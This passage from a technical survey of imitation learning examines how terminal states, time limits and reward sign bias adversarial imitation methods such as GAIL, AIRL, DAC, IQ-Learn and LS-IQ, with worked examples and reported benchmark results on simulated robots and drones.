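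In such an environment, the learner can use later steps to work out what to do in states that no recording covers. Suppose a task has two steps and two good states, each equally likely at the start and after every correct action. Both recordings start in state 1, and one of them moves to state 2 at the second step. The cloned policy has no example for state 2 at the first step, so when it starts there, it guesses and is wrong half the time. It loses half a point on average.

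A learner that matches distributions can't fix the mismatch at the first step, because it starts in state 2 half the time whatever it does. But a wrong action in state 2 would put it in the bad state at the second step, which never appears in the recordings. Only the correct action keeps the second-step mismatch at zero, so the learner chooses it.

The same reasoning applies to every step except the last, which has no later step to guide it. A mistake at the last step loses at most 1 point, so the total loss is at most on the order of min{1, √(|S|/N)}, however long the task is. The world with the rare states and the dead end, where learners without practice lose the most, has this structure. With 9,999 recordings of 1,000 steps, guessing in unfamiliar states lost about 543 points there, while the new bound is about 0.1, ignoring constant factors.

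The theorem assumes that the learner knows the transition probabilities, though Xu and colleagues expect similar results if it can estimate its own state distribution accurately through practice. Without the special structure, the loss can still grow in proportion to H. In their worst case, the robot never leaves its starting state, so later steps give no information about earlier actions and the task becomes H separate problems.

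### Bounds for tasks without an end

For discounted tasks that never end, the effective number of steps is 1/(1 − γ). Viano and colleagues study linear Markov decision processes, in which known features determine both the transition probabilities and the costs through unknown weights. With d features, their algorithm comes within ε of the expert using on the order of

d/((1 − γ)²ε²)

demonstrations of geometrically distributed length. For ten features, γ = 0.99 and a permitted loss of 1 point out of 100, this is 100,000 demonstrations, leaving out constants and logarithms. Doubling the effective horizon quadruples the number.

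The method in *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Moulin, Neu and Viano, 2025) needs on the order of B²/((1 − γ)²ε²) expert samples, where B is a limit on the size of the reward weights. Each sample is the feature vector of a single step drawn from the expert's discounted occupancy measure. The learner doesn't have to see the expert's actions, so a video of someone driving could be enough if it shows everything the reward depends on.

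Viano and colleagues present the factor 1/(1 − γ)² as a large improvement on cloning, for which they cite a bound with 1/(1 − γ)⁴. The log-loss analysis of Foster, Block and Misra weakens that comparison. In their analysis, cloning an expert who acts randomly requires a number of recordings that grows with the square of the maximum total reward, which is also 1/(1 − γ)² if each step can earn 1 point. The linear methods still offer a bound that depends on the number of features instead of the size of the policy class.

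In exchange, they need a lot of practice. In the example with ten features, the bound of Viano and colleagues allows for 10¹⁹ practice steps. Moulin and colleagues reduce this to 10¹² runs of 100 steps on average, or 10¹⁴ steps, which would take a robot about 63,000 years at 50 steps a second. Moulin and colleagues also prove that a learner that doesn't see the expert's actions needs at least on the order of d/((1 − γ)²ε²) runs, or 100,000 in this example, even with unlimited expert data.

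### Thinned recordings and the case against cloning

In the thinned recordings that Ho and Ermon used to compare GAIL with cloning, a 1,000-step run leaves only 50 state-action pairs. Their scores for two tasks, on which the expert scored 3,571 and 6,717, show how much this matters:

| Thinned recordings | Hopper, cloning | Hopper, GAIL | Walker, cloning | Walker, GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 51 | 3,614 | 32 | 4,878 |
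| 11 | 1,026 | 3,615 | 5,947 | 6,850 |
| 18 | 1,949 | 3,601 | 1,264 | 6,965 |
| 25 | 3,384 | 3,561 | 1,599 | 6,832 |

Thinning removes 95% of the examples that cloning trains on. It affects an estimate of where the expert spends its time much less, because neighbouring steps are similar and the remaining steps still cover every part of the run. On Hopper, cloning reached 95% of the expert's score with 25 thinned recordings, which contain about 1,250 state-action pairs. Four complete recordings would have contained 4,000 pairs, though from fewer separate runs.

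Cloning's results on Walker are also erratic, as it scored much worse when trained on more data. Ho and Ermon averaged over several trained policies only on their simpler tasks, so each score in the table appears to come from a single policy. One unlucky training run could explain the drop.

A similar question arose about ValueDICE, which matches occupancy measures and can learn from recordings alone. *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching* (2019) introduced it and reported that cloning usually failed with one recording but reached the expert's level with ten. *Rethinking ValueDice* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2022) found that policies cloned from one complete recording came close to the expert, as ValueDICE did, when trained with weight decay, a standard penalty on large network weights. The original ValueDICE code already included a penalty of this kind.

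Li and colleagues also set ValueDICE's discount factor to zero, so later states no longer affected its objective. It still outperformed ordinary cloning, so its advantage can't have come from matching long-run behaviour. Without practice, such a method can only adjust actions in the recorded states, as cloning does. For a simpler form of distribution matching, they proved that the cloned policy is the only optimal solution when there is one recording and finitely many states. When they thinned the recordings, ValueDICE did worse than GAIL and the method of Kostrikov and colleagues, both of which use practice.

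The same four researchers wrote this study and the Hopper analysis in which cloning lost 2,543 points, so part of that loss may reflect how they trained the cloned policy.

The earlier comparisons are therefore weak evidence that GAIL beats a well-trained cloned policy when the full recordings are available, and few engineers would discard 95% of their data. But cloning may not work as well on other tasks. Li and colleagues note that these simulated robots respond to each action in a fixed way and start from only a few positions, so one recording shows most of what the robot will encounter. One recording would show much less of what a robot might encounter in a warehouse where people and boxes move around.

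### The cost of practice and the states it misses

Ho and Ermon's simulated humanoid practised for 75 million steps. At 50 steps a second, a real robot would need more than 17 days of continuous practice, and it would fall often at the start. Ho and Ermon suggest starting from a cloned policy to save time. Most of this practice has to take place in a simulator, which must be accurate in the states that matter.

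If the learner reaches a state that the expert never visited, the classifier gives it a low reward, which doesn't indicate how to get back. A humanoid that falls over has to discover how to stand up. It may settle on a violent movement that no human would make, because the reward penalizes only the time spent in unfamiliar states.

The policy's behavior in a state has no effect on the objective if neither the policy nor the expert reaches that state. For example, if the expert and the robot both stay on flat floors during training, the robot can match the expert's distribution perfectly and still do anything on its first ramp.

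Practice can't make up for recordings that are too short, either. In the earlier example, the recordings last ten minutes and the motor overheats after forty. If the robot also practises for ten minutes at a time, its motor never gets hot. If it practises for an hour, hot motors appear only in the learner's runs, so the classifier penalises them. The robot may then learn to stand still for much of the hour to keep the motor cool, even if the expert would have kept walking at a slower pace.

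## How terminal states distort a learned reward

GAIL rewards a learner at each step for resembling the expert, but many runs end when a walker falls over or an arm reaches its target. Most reinforcement learning code gives zero reward for everything after that. This does no harm when an engineer writes the reward, because she chooses the other rewards with the zero in mind. She can encourage a walker to stay upright by giving it 1 point per step until it falls, or encourage an arm to hurry by subtracting 1 point per step until it reaches its target.

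With a learned reward, nobody has chosen its level relative to zero. In an endless task the level wouldn't matter, since adding a constant c to every reward raises every policy's total by c/(1 − γ). If the run ends after T steps and earns nothing afterwards, the total rises by only

c · (1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, adding a constant c = 1 to the reward at every step raises the return of a 10-step run by 9.6 and that of a 100-step run by 63.4. Raising all the rewards by the same amount therefore favours long runs, and lowering them favours short ones, whatever the expert did.

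### Survival bias and termination bias

Let D be the classifier's probability that a state-action pair came from the expert. Ho and Ermon used D for the probability that it came from the learner, so their reward of −log D becomes −ln(1 − D) here. The table shows three common ways to turn D into a reward. The last is from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a method related to GAIL and designed to recover a reward that still works when the environment changes.

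| Reward | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive: −ln(1 − D) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| Always negative: ln D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| AIRL: ln D − ln(1 − D) | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |

Suppose D is 0.1 at every step because the learner still imitates poorly. With γ = 0.99, continuing forever is worth about 10.5 points under the positive reward and −230 under the negative one, while ending the run is worth zero under both. The positive reward therefore gives the learner an incentive to prolong the run however poor its imitation is (survival bias), while the negative reward gives it an incentive to end the run by any available means (termination bias).

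AIRL's reward can be positive or negative, so its bias can change during training. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that an untrained policy is easy to recognise, which makes most early rewards negative and often leads the learner to end its runs early. Even later in training, if the classifier is optimal, the average AIRL reward over the learner's own steps stays below zero until the two distributions match. But the reward can still be positive in particular states. A half-trained learner seldom reaches the final stage of a task, so D is above 1/2 there and every step has a positive reward. The learner then collects more reward by staying near the end of the task than by finishing it.

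*Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* (Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues, 2025) describes termination bias in simulated drivers trained with AIRL. During training, a vehicle's run ended when it crashed or left the road. Because AIRL's rewards were mostly negative, the drivers often learned to crash or leave the road as fast as possible. GraphAIRL, an earlier model from the same group, added 5 to every reward. The new method continually adjusts the added amount to keep the average reward at a chosen target. Applied to GraphAIRL, it cut the collision rate from 1.38% to 0.70% on one dataset and from 1.09% to 0.67% on another.

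The fixed bonus encourages survival by changing which behaviour is optimal. Konstantinidis and colleagues say it leaves the optimal behaviour according to the classifier unchanged, but that would be true only if runs could not end. With their discount factor of 0.95, 5 extra points per step are worth up to 100 points to a driver who never crashes. The designer has to decide how large the bonus should be. When the researchers set the target too high, the simulated vehicles crashed less but ended up further from where the real ones had gone.

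### A detour that earns more than the expert's path

Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate survival bias with three states. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, where the run ends. The learner can also move back from state 2 to state 1. Suppose it makes this detour once, so its path is 1, 2, 1, 2, goal.

The move from 1 to 2 makes up half of the learner's steps and half of the expert's, so the best classifier gives it D = 1/2. The move to the goal makes up a quarter of the learner's steps and half of the expert's, which gives D = 2/3. The expert never moves back, so D is 0 for that move. The positive reward is therefore −ln(1/2) = 0.693 for moving from 1 to 2, −ln(1/3) = 1.099 for reaching the goal and 0 for moving back. With γ = 0.99, the two paths earn

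expert: 0.693 + 0.99 × 1.099 = 1.78

detour: 0.693 + 0 + 0.99² × 0.693 + 0.99³ × 1.099 = 2.44

The detour earns more even though the classifier has made no mistake. The original article uses base-10 logarithms, which shrink both totals by the same factor and so don't change their order. The expert's path would earn more only if the reward for moving from 1 to 2 were less than about 2% of the reward for reaching the goal.

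A learner that moves back and forth forever does better still, scoring 0.693/(1 − 0.99²) = 34.8 points. Finishing would be better only if the reward for the last move were more than about 34.5. For that, the classifier would have to estimate less than about a one in 10¹⁵ chance that the move came from the learner.

In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) work out how high the discount factor γ must be for a learner to prefer looping to finishing. They assume a classifier that gives a reward of R for the expert's action and zero for any other. A learner can follow the expert until the last step and then alternate forever between a wrong action and a right one. The return from this loop is at least as high as from finishing if γ ≥ 1 − γ², which holds when γ is above about 0.618. At γ = 0.99, the endless loop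 is worth about 50 times as much as the final step it replaces.

### Learning a reward for the time after the end

Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC), the method that Kostrikov and colleagues propose, also applies the classifier to what happens after a run ends. An absorbing state, which the robot enters at the end and never leaves, represents all of that time. Each step there earns a learned reward r instead of zero. In the three-state example, the expert gets to the absorbing state after two steps and the detour gets there after four, so the totals become

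expert: 1.78 + r · 0.99²/(1 − 0.99) = 1.78 + 98.0r

detour: 2.44 + r · 0.99⁴/(1 − 0.99) = 2.44 + 96.1r

The expert's path is better once r exceeds about 0.34, and DAC's classifier would produce a larger reward than that. If every run contributes one step in the absorbing state, that step is a third of the expert's data and a fifth of the learner's, which gives D = 5/8 and r = 0.98. The other rewards change a little, but the expert's path is still better. Once the learner has matched the expert, all the expert's steps earn 0.693, including those in the absorbing state, and a detour only adds a step that earns nothing.

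The procedure for preparing the data is short:

1. Check whether the run reached a real terminal state. If it didn't, leave it as it is.
2. Change the last transition so that it leads to the absorbing state. The code represents this state as a list of zeros plus an extra indicator, which is 1 here and 0 everywhere else.
3. Append one transition from the absorbing state to itself.
4. Do this to every demonstration and every practice run before training the classifier and the policy on them.

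One appended transition can represent an endless stay in the absorbing state because the learner repeatedly updates its value estimate for that state to r plus γ times the current estimate, which brings it towards r/(1 − γ). Kostrikov and colleagues also tried crediting the last real step with γr/(1 − γ) directly, but training was much less stable, so they didn't use this method. The instability is probably due to the large multiplier. With γ = 0.99, a change of 0.1 in the classifier's reward immediately shifts the credited amount by 9.9, whereas repeated updates spread the effect over many training steps.

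A learned r can also correct termination bias. Suppose an expert walker never falls, and the designer uses the always-negative reward. The absorbing state then appears only in the learner's runs, and D might be 0.01 there. Lying on the floor forever gives a total reward of about −460, while clumsy walking with D = 0.1 gives about −230, so the learner has a reason to stay up. The same principle applies to methods that learn values without a separate reward, such as *LS-IQ* (2023).

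### What the bias achieves by itself

To see how much survival bias contributes to good scores, Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the trained classifier with one that output 0.5 for every pair. The learner then had no demonstrations and received a reward of 0.693 at every step. On Hopper, it still scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score and more than behaviour cloning achieved with thinned recordings. A Hopper episode ends when the robot gets into a bad pose, so a constant reward at every step is enough to teach it some balance.

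The same bias did harm on two tasks with a simulated Kuka robot arm. The arm had to touch one of three blocks in as few frames as possible, or push one block next to another. People recorded 600 demonstrations with a virtual-reality headset and a hand controller, which the researchers used without thinning. With the positive reward and no absorbing state, the learner failed completely. DAC learned both tasks quickly from the same demonstrations. The failure can't have come from a shortage of data, because the learner was following a reward that favored not finishing.

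Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) ran the largest test of these choices in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, training more than 500,000 agents while varying over 50 design decisions. In five of their ten tasks, episode length varied and longer episodes went with better behaviour. On these tasks, the positive reward performed much better than the others when there was no absorbing state, but adding one removed its advantage. They conclude that much of the learning came more from the reward's sign than from imitating the expert.

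### Neutral rewards and several kinds of ending

Jena and colleagues identified DAC's use of the same absorbing state for all endings as a weakness. Suppose a robot's run ends either when it reaches its goal or when it touches lava. If the learner already matches the expert, every expert step and every step in the absorbing state earns 0.693. Touching the lava replaces one of those steps with a step that earns nothing, so it lowers the total reward by at most 0.693 out of 69.3. A learner could easily miss a difference of 1%. Giving each kind of ending its own absorbing state would make the difference large, provided the environment indicates which kind has occurred.

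The paper proposes dropping the absorbing state and using AIRL's reward formula, which is "neutral" in that it can be positive or negative. Suppose the classifier gives a reward of R for an expert action and −R for any other. Each gain in a loop is then followed by a loss, and the paper shows that looping never scores higher than finishing, whatever the discount factor. Ending the run early with a wrong action also scores worse than the expert's path, because the last step gives −R instead of R.

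Tests of the idea used five small grid tasks and 1,000 expert runs of about ten steps each. Empty and DoorKey end only at the goal. In GoToDoor and RedBlueDoors, opening the wrong door also ends the run, as does touching lava in DistShift. The table shows how often each learner completed the task.

| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
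| Always negative | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Constant penalty, no demonstrations | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| DAC | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Neutral | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

Scores with the positive reward clearly collapse. The neutral reward's lead over the negative one is less certain, since each figure comes from three trained policies with 20 runs each. On GoToDoor, the difference is about two runs out of 60. DAC's low scores also come from the researchers' own version, which used a different training algorithm from the original.

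The argument about early endings also has a gap, because it compares the expert's path with the best possible early ending, in which the learner acts perfectly until its last step. A real learner may take the expert's action only 30% of the time, losing 0.4R per step on average. With γ = 0.99, ending the episode immediately then avoids a discounted loss of about 40R.

*Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang, 2021) supports this with experiments on simulated robots. Agents trained with the neutral reward scored between −0.004 and 0.014 on Ant, Hopper and Walker2d, where an expert scores about 1. Agents trained with the positive reward scored at least 1 on all three. HalfCheetah and Reacher never end early, and there all eight reward formulas tested scored between 0.89 and 1.11. The formulas therefore differ mainly in how they handle endings. A reward of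 e^D, which gives at least 1 point for even the least convincing step, reached only 0.56 on Hopper and 0.24 on Walker2d. Wang suspects that rewarding unrealistic steps so highly damages the early stages of learning.

Neutral rewards work when there are few ways to fail and the expert's runs are short, as on the grids, but they don't remove the bias in general. DAC is the sounder correction because it learns from the demonstrations whether ending a run is good, though it needs to distinguish between endings that mean different things.

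### Diagnostic tasks for termination bias

Looking for this bias in a robot simulation is slow and confusing because many other things can go wrong. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) isolates it with two tiny tasks. In both, the learner starts in state 0 and always moves to state 1. From there it can go back to state 0 or end the run by moving to state 2. Each run lasts at most ten steps. In EarlyTerm+, every state is worth 1 point, so the best policy alternates between states 0 and 1 until time runs out. In EarlyTerm−, every state is worth −1, so the best policy moves to state 2 at the first chance.

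A method with a built-in preference for long runs passes the first test without learning anything, but it fails the second. Two implementations of GAIL followed this pattern, matching the expert on EarlyTerm+ but doing worse than random actions on EarlyTerm−. A third showed the reverse pattern. A researcher comparing GAIL with a new method on a task such as Hopper could therefore get a different result depending on which implementation she used.

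Freire and colleagues also tested a method that learns rewards from comparisons between short clips. It performed like an expert in some training runs and like a random policy in others. The clips all had the same length, so adding a constant to the reward changed the total for both clips in a comparison equally. The comparisons therefore couldn't determine the sign of the learned reward, which depended on the random starting weights.

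### What the end of an episode gives away

*imitation* (Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues, 2022) presents an open-source library of imitation and reward-learning methods. The library's documentation contains an objection that applies even to a method with no bias. Whoever writes the rule that ends an episode knows what the task is, so the rule can reveal information about the task. For example, an episode ends when the pole falls in CartPole, or when the car reaches the top of the hill in MountainCar. According to the library's maintainers, a learner can solve either task by learning one bit, the sign of the reward.

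DAC corrects the bias but leaves this leak in place. A walking learner with an absorbing state soon learns that its own runs end in falls and the expert's don't. It still has to learn that falling is bad, but not how to recognize a fall, because the simulator has a hand-tuned fall detector. The maintainers write that DAC's correction only allows different algorithms to exploit the leak equally well. Even a fair comparison between two methods could therefore be a poor guide to how well either would work without a detector.

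They recommend fixed-horizon evaluation, in which every run lasts the same number of steps. In the library's versions of Hopper, Ant and Walker, the simulation continues after a fall, and the robot spends the remaining steps on the floor. Adding a constant to the reward then changes every total by the same amount, and the learner must learn from the recordings that lying on the floor is wrong. Freezing a fallen robot in a special end state for the remaining steps would also make the runs equally long, but the special state would still reveal every fall.

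Gleave and colleagues tested their implementations in this way, with five training runs per method:

| | Hopper | Walker | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | −60 | −22 | −356 |
| Expert | 2,631 | 2,673 | 2,408 |
| GAIL | 2,671 | 2,643 | 2,126 |
| AIRL | 2,675 | 722 | −110 |
| Behaviour cloning | 2,243 | 2,512 | 1,953 |

GAIL came close to the expert even without early endings, so its success on these robots can't depend entirely on them. AIRL matched the expert on Hopper, where Wang's learner with the same reward formula had scored nothing when episodes could end early. The two set-ups differ in other ways, but we would expect this result if termination bias had caused the earlier failure. AIRL did badly on Ant and Walker even with a fixed horizon, so termination bias can't be its only problem.

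The library enforces the recommendation by raising an error when someone tries to train GAIL or AIRL on episodes of variable length. Users can turn this check off. The check doesn't apply to behaviour cloning or DAgger, because they learn from single transitions and can't use the length of an episode.

With a fixed horizon, a robot that falls in the first second spends the rest of its practice run on the floor, where it learns little about walking. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000-step runs for simulated robots but kept the natural endings of small arcade games, because a fixed length made performance much worse. AIRL did slightly better than GAIL on the robots but poorly on the games. The paper suggests this was probably because AIRL's mostly negative rewards favoured losing quickly.

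Chirra and colleagues also used a language model to search for a better reward formula, scoring 200 candidates on Space Invaders. The winning formula's reward is always between 0 and 1, so it shares GAIL's survival bias. Because the player wants to prolong the game, the search may have favoured that bias as well as better imitation. Survival bias can't fully explain the results, though, since the new formula beat GAIL, whose reward is also always positive, and had a higher mean score than the other formulas on the robot tasks with fixed-length episodes.

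An easy check would help in any study that lets episodes end naturally: train two learners without demonstrations, one on a constant reward of 1 and the other on a constant reward of −1, and report their scores alongside the others. These constant rewards would account for a third of the expert's performance on Hopper and all of it on the Empty grid.

### When an ending is legitimate information

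The maintainers accept variable episode lengths when the rule for ending an episode is trivial and the behaviour is complex. For example, a robot that has to solve a Rubik's cube learns almost nothing about the cube from a signal that it has fallen over. The maintainers still ask researchers to disclose the signal.

An engineer who wants a working robot has less reason to worry about the leak than someone comparing algorithms. If a drone has a collision sensor, it doesn't need to infer from demonstrations that collisions are bad. In *RAPID*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025) train a drone to fly through forests at about 7 metres per second, and treat both reaching the goal and colliding as absorbing states. They found that defining and handling these states properly is especially difficult when the drone flies fast and relies on camera images. A signal for collisions or falls also helps only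 if it is available wherever the robot trains. A designer who relies on a simulator's fall detector must build one for the real robot before continuing the training there.

*Arrive and Survive* (2026) learns to reach goals without demonstrations, using the end of a run as an explicit one-bit signal of failure. The method estimates how much of a policy's discounted future lies in each possible goal state. If a run fails after 100 steps, its recorded steps make up only 63% of that future at γ = 0.99. An estimator that scales this share up to 100% will rate the policy as if it had survived. The method corrects this by tracking the missing share, and the corrected learner survives more often and reaches more goals.

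In imitation, endings can also mislead the learner when its runs and the expert's end under different rules. Orsini and colleagues found this with human demonstrations of opening a door and hammering a nail. The people could stop whenever they thought they had finished, and some took more than 200 steps. The learner's runs always lasted exactly 200 steps, so it sometimes could not match the human distribution of states, however well it opened the door. The positive reward worked best with these demonstrations, whereas AIRL's had worked best with demonstrations from trained policies. Orsini and colleagues suspect that this is because the mismatch measure behind the positive reward limits the penalty for visiting a state that the expert never visits. The measure behind AIRL's reward has no such limit, so a learner with 50 steps left after opening the door can be penalized heavily just for standing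 there.

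## Recordings of endless tasks that are cut off by a time limit

Suppose one walker falls over at step 1,000, and another is still walking when its recording stops at step 1,000. Both recordings have the same length, but only the fall ends the task itself. If walking earns 1 point per step, the fallen walker will earn nothing more. The other walker's future rewards, discounted with γ = 0.99, add up to 100 points if it never falls.

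*Handling Time Limits*, a page in the documentation of Gymnasium, a library of reinforcement learning environments, calls an ending like the fall "termination" and a cut-off from outside the task "truncation". Before version 0.26, the library's environments returned a single "done" signal for both. Programmers often used this signal to decide whether a run had any future value, so their learners treated a walker still upright at the time limit like one that had fallen.

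### Estimating the part that nobody recorded

Most reinforcement learning methods handle the future by bootstrapping, which means using the learner's current value estimate in place of rewards it hasn't seen. After a step with reward r that leads to state s′, the learner moves its estimate for the previous state towards a target:

- after a termination, the target is r
- after any other step, including the last one before a time limit, the target is r + γV(s′)

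Treating the time limit as a true end removes γV(s′) from the final target. The true value of the walker that never falls is 100 at every step, but counting only the rewards up to the cut-off gives much lower values near the end:

| Steps left before the cut-off | Value if the cut-off counts as the end | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.996 | 0.004 |
| 458 | 99 | 1 |
| 100 | 63 | 37 |
| 10 | 9.6 | 90.4 |
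| 1 | 1 | 99 |

The learner's input usually doesn't include the number of steps left, so the error affects value estimates throughout the run. With 1,000-step runs in which all strides look alike, one target in 1,000 omits future rewards, and the estimate converges to the solution of V = 1 + 0.99 × 0.999 × V, which is about 91. A walker with a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling at each step would have the same value. With 200-step runs, the estimate drops to 67, the same effect as lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.985.

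In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues tested the correction on tasks with known rewards. In a small grid, one goal gave 50 points, another gave 20, and each run lasted at most three steps. A learner that treated the time limit as the end of the task always headed for the nearest goal. One that bootstrapped at the time limit learned to head for the 50-point goal, even from squares too far away to reach it in one run. On Hopper, a learner trained with bootstrapping in runs of 200 steps could hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

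The mistake does more harm when a learner stores its practice steps and reuses them, as DAC does. The states in which time runs out change as the policy improves, so old cut-offs become misleading. In another grid task, Pardo and colleagues found that performance fell quickly as the store grew, but that its size hardly mattered when the learner bootstrapped at the time limit.

When a task really does end at a fixed time, the time limit is a termination, and the learner needs to know how much time remains. When Pardo and colleagues gave the Hopper agent this information in 300-step runs, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain distance. This would be sensible in a race, but it would make a robot on an endless patrol fall over.

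Bootstrapping also can't reveal anything that happens only after the cut-off, such as a motor overheating after forty minutes when every run lasts ten.

### Reading the reward from a value function

GAIL and DAC first learn a reward with a classifier and then learn values from it. Another family of methods learns the values directly and works out the reward from them. Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s, and V(s′) the value of the next state. The inverse Bellman operator gives the reward that would make these values correct:

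r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)]

If the walker's value is 100 before and after a step, the implied reward is 100 − 99 = 1. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021) prove in *IQ-Learn* that for a fixed policy, each reward function corresponds to exactly one Q-function. Their values also include a bonus for unpredictable actions, which the examples here leave out.

IQ-Learn, the method they introduce, needs only one function because Q also determines the policy. The policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)). With r_Q for the implied reward, IQ-Learn looks for the Q that maximises

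E_expert[r_Q] − (1 − γ)E[V(s₀)] − c · E_expert[r_Q²]

The first term favours high rewards on the expert's steps. The second subtracts the average reward of the learner's policy, which depends only on the value of the starting state s₀ because the values of all later states cancel when the discounted rewards are summed. The third term penalises large rewards. In continuous tasks, a separate network must approximate the policy, but there is still no classifier to train.

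Garg and colleagues report that IQ-Learn, given one demonstration of a simulated humanoid, scored 5,227, compared with 5,313 for the expert, 381 for DAC and 233 for GAIL. On Hopper, the rewards it implied had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones. But *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that the first two terms of IQ-Learn's objective don't change if all the action values in a state rise by the same amount, even when that amount differs between states. These shifts are the same shaping terms that leave the expert's reward undetermined in an endless recording, so only the penalty or some further assumption can select one reward. *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (2025) adds that the objective can be hard to optimise, which makes IQ-Learn depend heavily on such penalties.

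### Why a repeating gait leaves the values without a scale

Suppose a recording shows 100 steps of steady walking, and the learner wants an implied reward of 1 at each step. Each step gives one equation, V(s) = 1 + 0.99V(s′), so there are 100 equations for the values of 101 states. The learner can choose any value for the last state and then work backwards:

| Value chosen for the last state | Resulting value of the first state | Implied reward at every step |
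|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 429 | 1 |

If the recording ended in an absorbing state with a known value, only one row would be possible. *LS-IQ* points out that recordings of cyclic tasks, such as walking, usually stop at a fixed length without reaching an absorbing state. This leaves the scale of the Q-function undetermined and makes training more erratic.

A gait that returned to exactly the same state would also fix the scale, because the first and last values would have to be equal, and only 100 satisfies that. But real strides are never identical, and even a perfect loop fixes the scale only weakly. If every value is 150 instead of 100, the implied reward is 150 − 148.5 = 1.5 instead of 1, so an error of 50 in the values causes an error of only 0.5 in the rewards that the learner is trying to fit.

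### The remedies in LS-IQ

LS-IQ is a modified version of IQ-Learn that penalises large rewards on both the expert's steps and the learner's. With the settings that its developers used in one of their tests, this is equivalent to minimising

½E_expert[(r_Q − 2)²] + ½E_learner[(r_Q + 2)²]

apart from a term for unpredictability. The implied reward therefore moves towards 2 on expert steps and −2 on learner steps. If the expert spends 4% of its time at the charger and the learner 8%, the best compromise there is −0.67. If the learner spends 2%, it is 0.67. Since every reward lies between −2 and 2, every value must lie between −200 and 200 at γ = 0.99. LS-IQ uses these limits in three ways.

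IQ-Learn assigns a value of zero to everything after a termination. LS-IQ instead uses r/(1 − γ), the total from earning r forever, which is 200 if the expert's run ended and −200 if the learner's did. A fall that occurs only in the learner's runs therefore gets the lowest possible value. If both the expert and the learner often reach a goal, the targets for that ending average about zero. LS-IQ can therefore distinguish a goal from lava by the step that leads there, whereas DAC's single absorbing state makes them look almost the same.

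This makes correct labels more important. If the code marks a time limit as a termination, a learner that is still walking well at step 1,000 gets a target of −200 for its last step.

For every recorded expert step, LS-IQ moves Q towards a fixed target instead of bootstrapping. The target is 2/(1 − 0.99) = 200, the value of earning the maximum reward forever. Because the last frame has the same target as the first, the scale of Q no longer depends on where the recording stops.

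LS-IQ computes its value targets from a slowly changing copy of the Q-function, as many methods do, and clips the copy's output to the range from −200 to 200. Errors can still change values within this range, but they can't grow without limit through bootstrapping.

The fixed target for expert steps introduces a bias towards the expert's data, and *LS-IQ* acknowledges that the result is no longer equivalent to the original problem. If the learner already matches the expert, the original objective gives every step a reward of 0, and so a value of 0. With the fixed target, half the data pull the value V towards 200 and the other half pull it towards −2 + 0.99V, so V settles at about 196. This rough calculation ignores the bonus for unpredictability.

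The fixed target also assigns the same future value to every recorded state. A recording that ends with the robot balanced and one that ends with it tipping over both get a target of 200 for the last step. LS-IQ thus sets the unknown continuation value by assuming that the expert was always doing well, which is reasonable for clips of steady walking but not for an expert who makes mistakes.

### What the experiments support

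The LS-IQ paper first tests the treatment of absorbing states in isolation, on a task where a point must move to the centre of a square arena. Entering a red area ends the run, and the expert never goes there. The learner solved the task with the closed-form value, but didn't reach the centre consistently with IQ-Learn's version of the operator because the penalty for ending the run was too small.

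The other tests used simulated robots:

| Test | Demonstrations | Training runs per method |
|---|---|---|
| Variants of LS-IQ on standard MuJoCo robots | 5 | 10 |
| Variants of LS-IQ on an Atlas humanoid | 100 | 10 |
| Main comparison on MuJoCo robots | 1, 5, 10 and 25 | 5 |

In the main comparison, on Hopper, Walker and other standard robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator, LS-IQ did at least as well as GAIL, IQ-Learn and two other methods. It did about as well when it wasn't given the expert's actions and inferred them from pairs of successive states, using a model trained on its own practice. One of IQ-Learn's two variants did poorly on Atlas, Walker and Hopper, where runs often end early. LS-IQ's developers attribute this to the zero value that the variant assigns after a run terminates.

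LS-IQ's developers also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. The fixed target for expert steps improved performance significantly, while two extra value functions that the theory called for had little effect. A cap on the bonus for unpredictable actions helped most on the humanoid, where that bonus has a large weight. The fixed target was one of the most useful parts but had the weakest justification. The developers call it only intuitively justified, and left it to future work to measure the bias and explain why it stabilises training.

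A separate test on the humanoid left out the fixed target to examine the other two remedies, clipping and the closed-form value. With both in place, the learner gave steps into absorbing states a value of about −200 and learned to walk. Without the closed-form value, those steps averaged between −2 and −6, and some training runs failed. In the failed runs, ordinary steps had an average value close to or below that of steps into absorbing states, so the learner had little reason to stay upright. When clipping was also removed, the values exploded and the scores varied widely.

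### Terminal states in drone flight

Kim and colleagues built RAPID, a drone system that flies through forests, on LS-IQ. They report that terminal states were a major source of instability in training, because drones at high speed often reach a goal or hit an obstacle, and the value of the absorbing state was bootstrapped from its own estimate. They instead calculated that value as r/(1 − γ) and kept bootstrapping for other states.

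The closed-form total made training less stable in DAC, probably because DAC's r comes from a classifier that keeps changing. In LS-IQ, r is constant, so the formula gives a fixed target.

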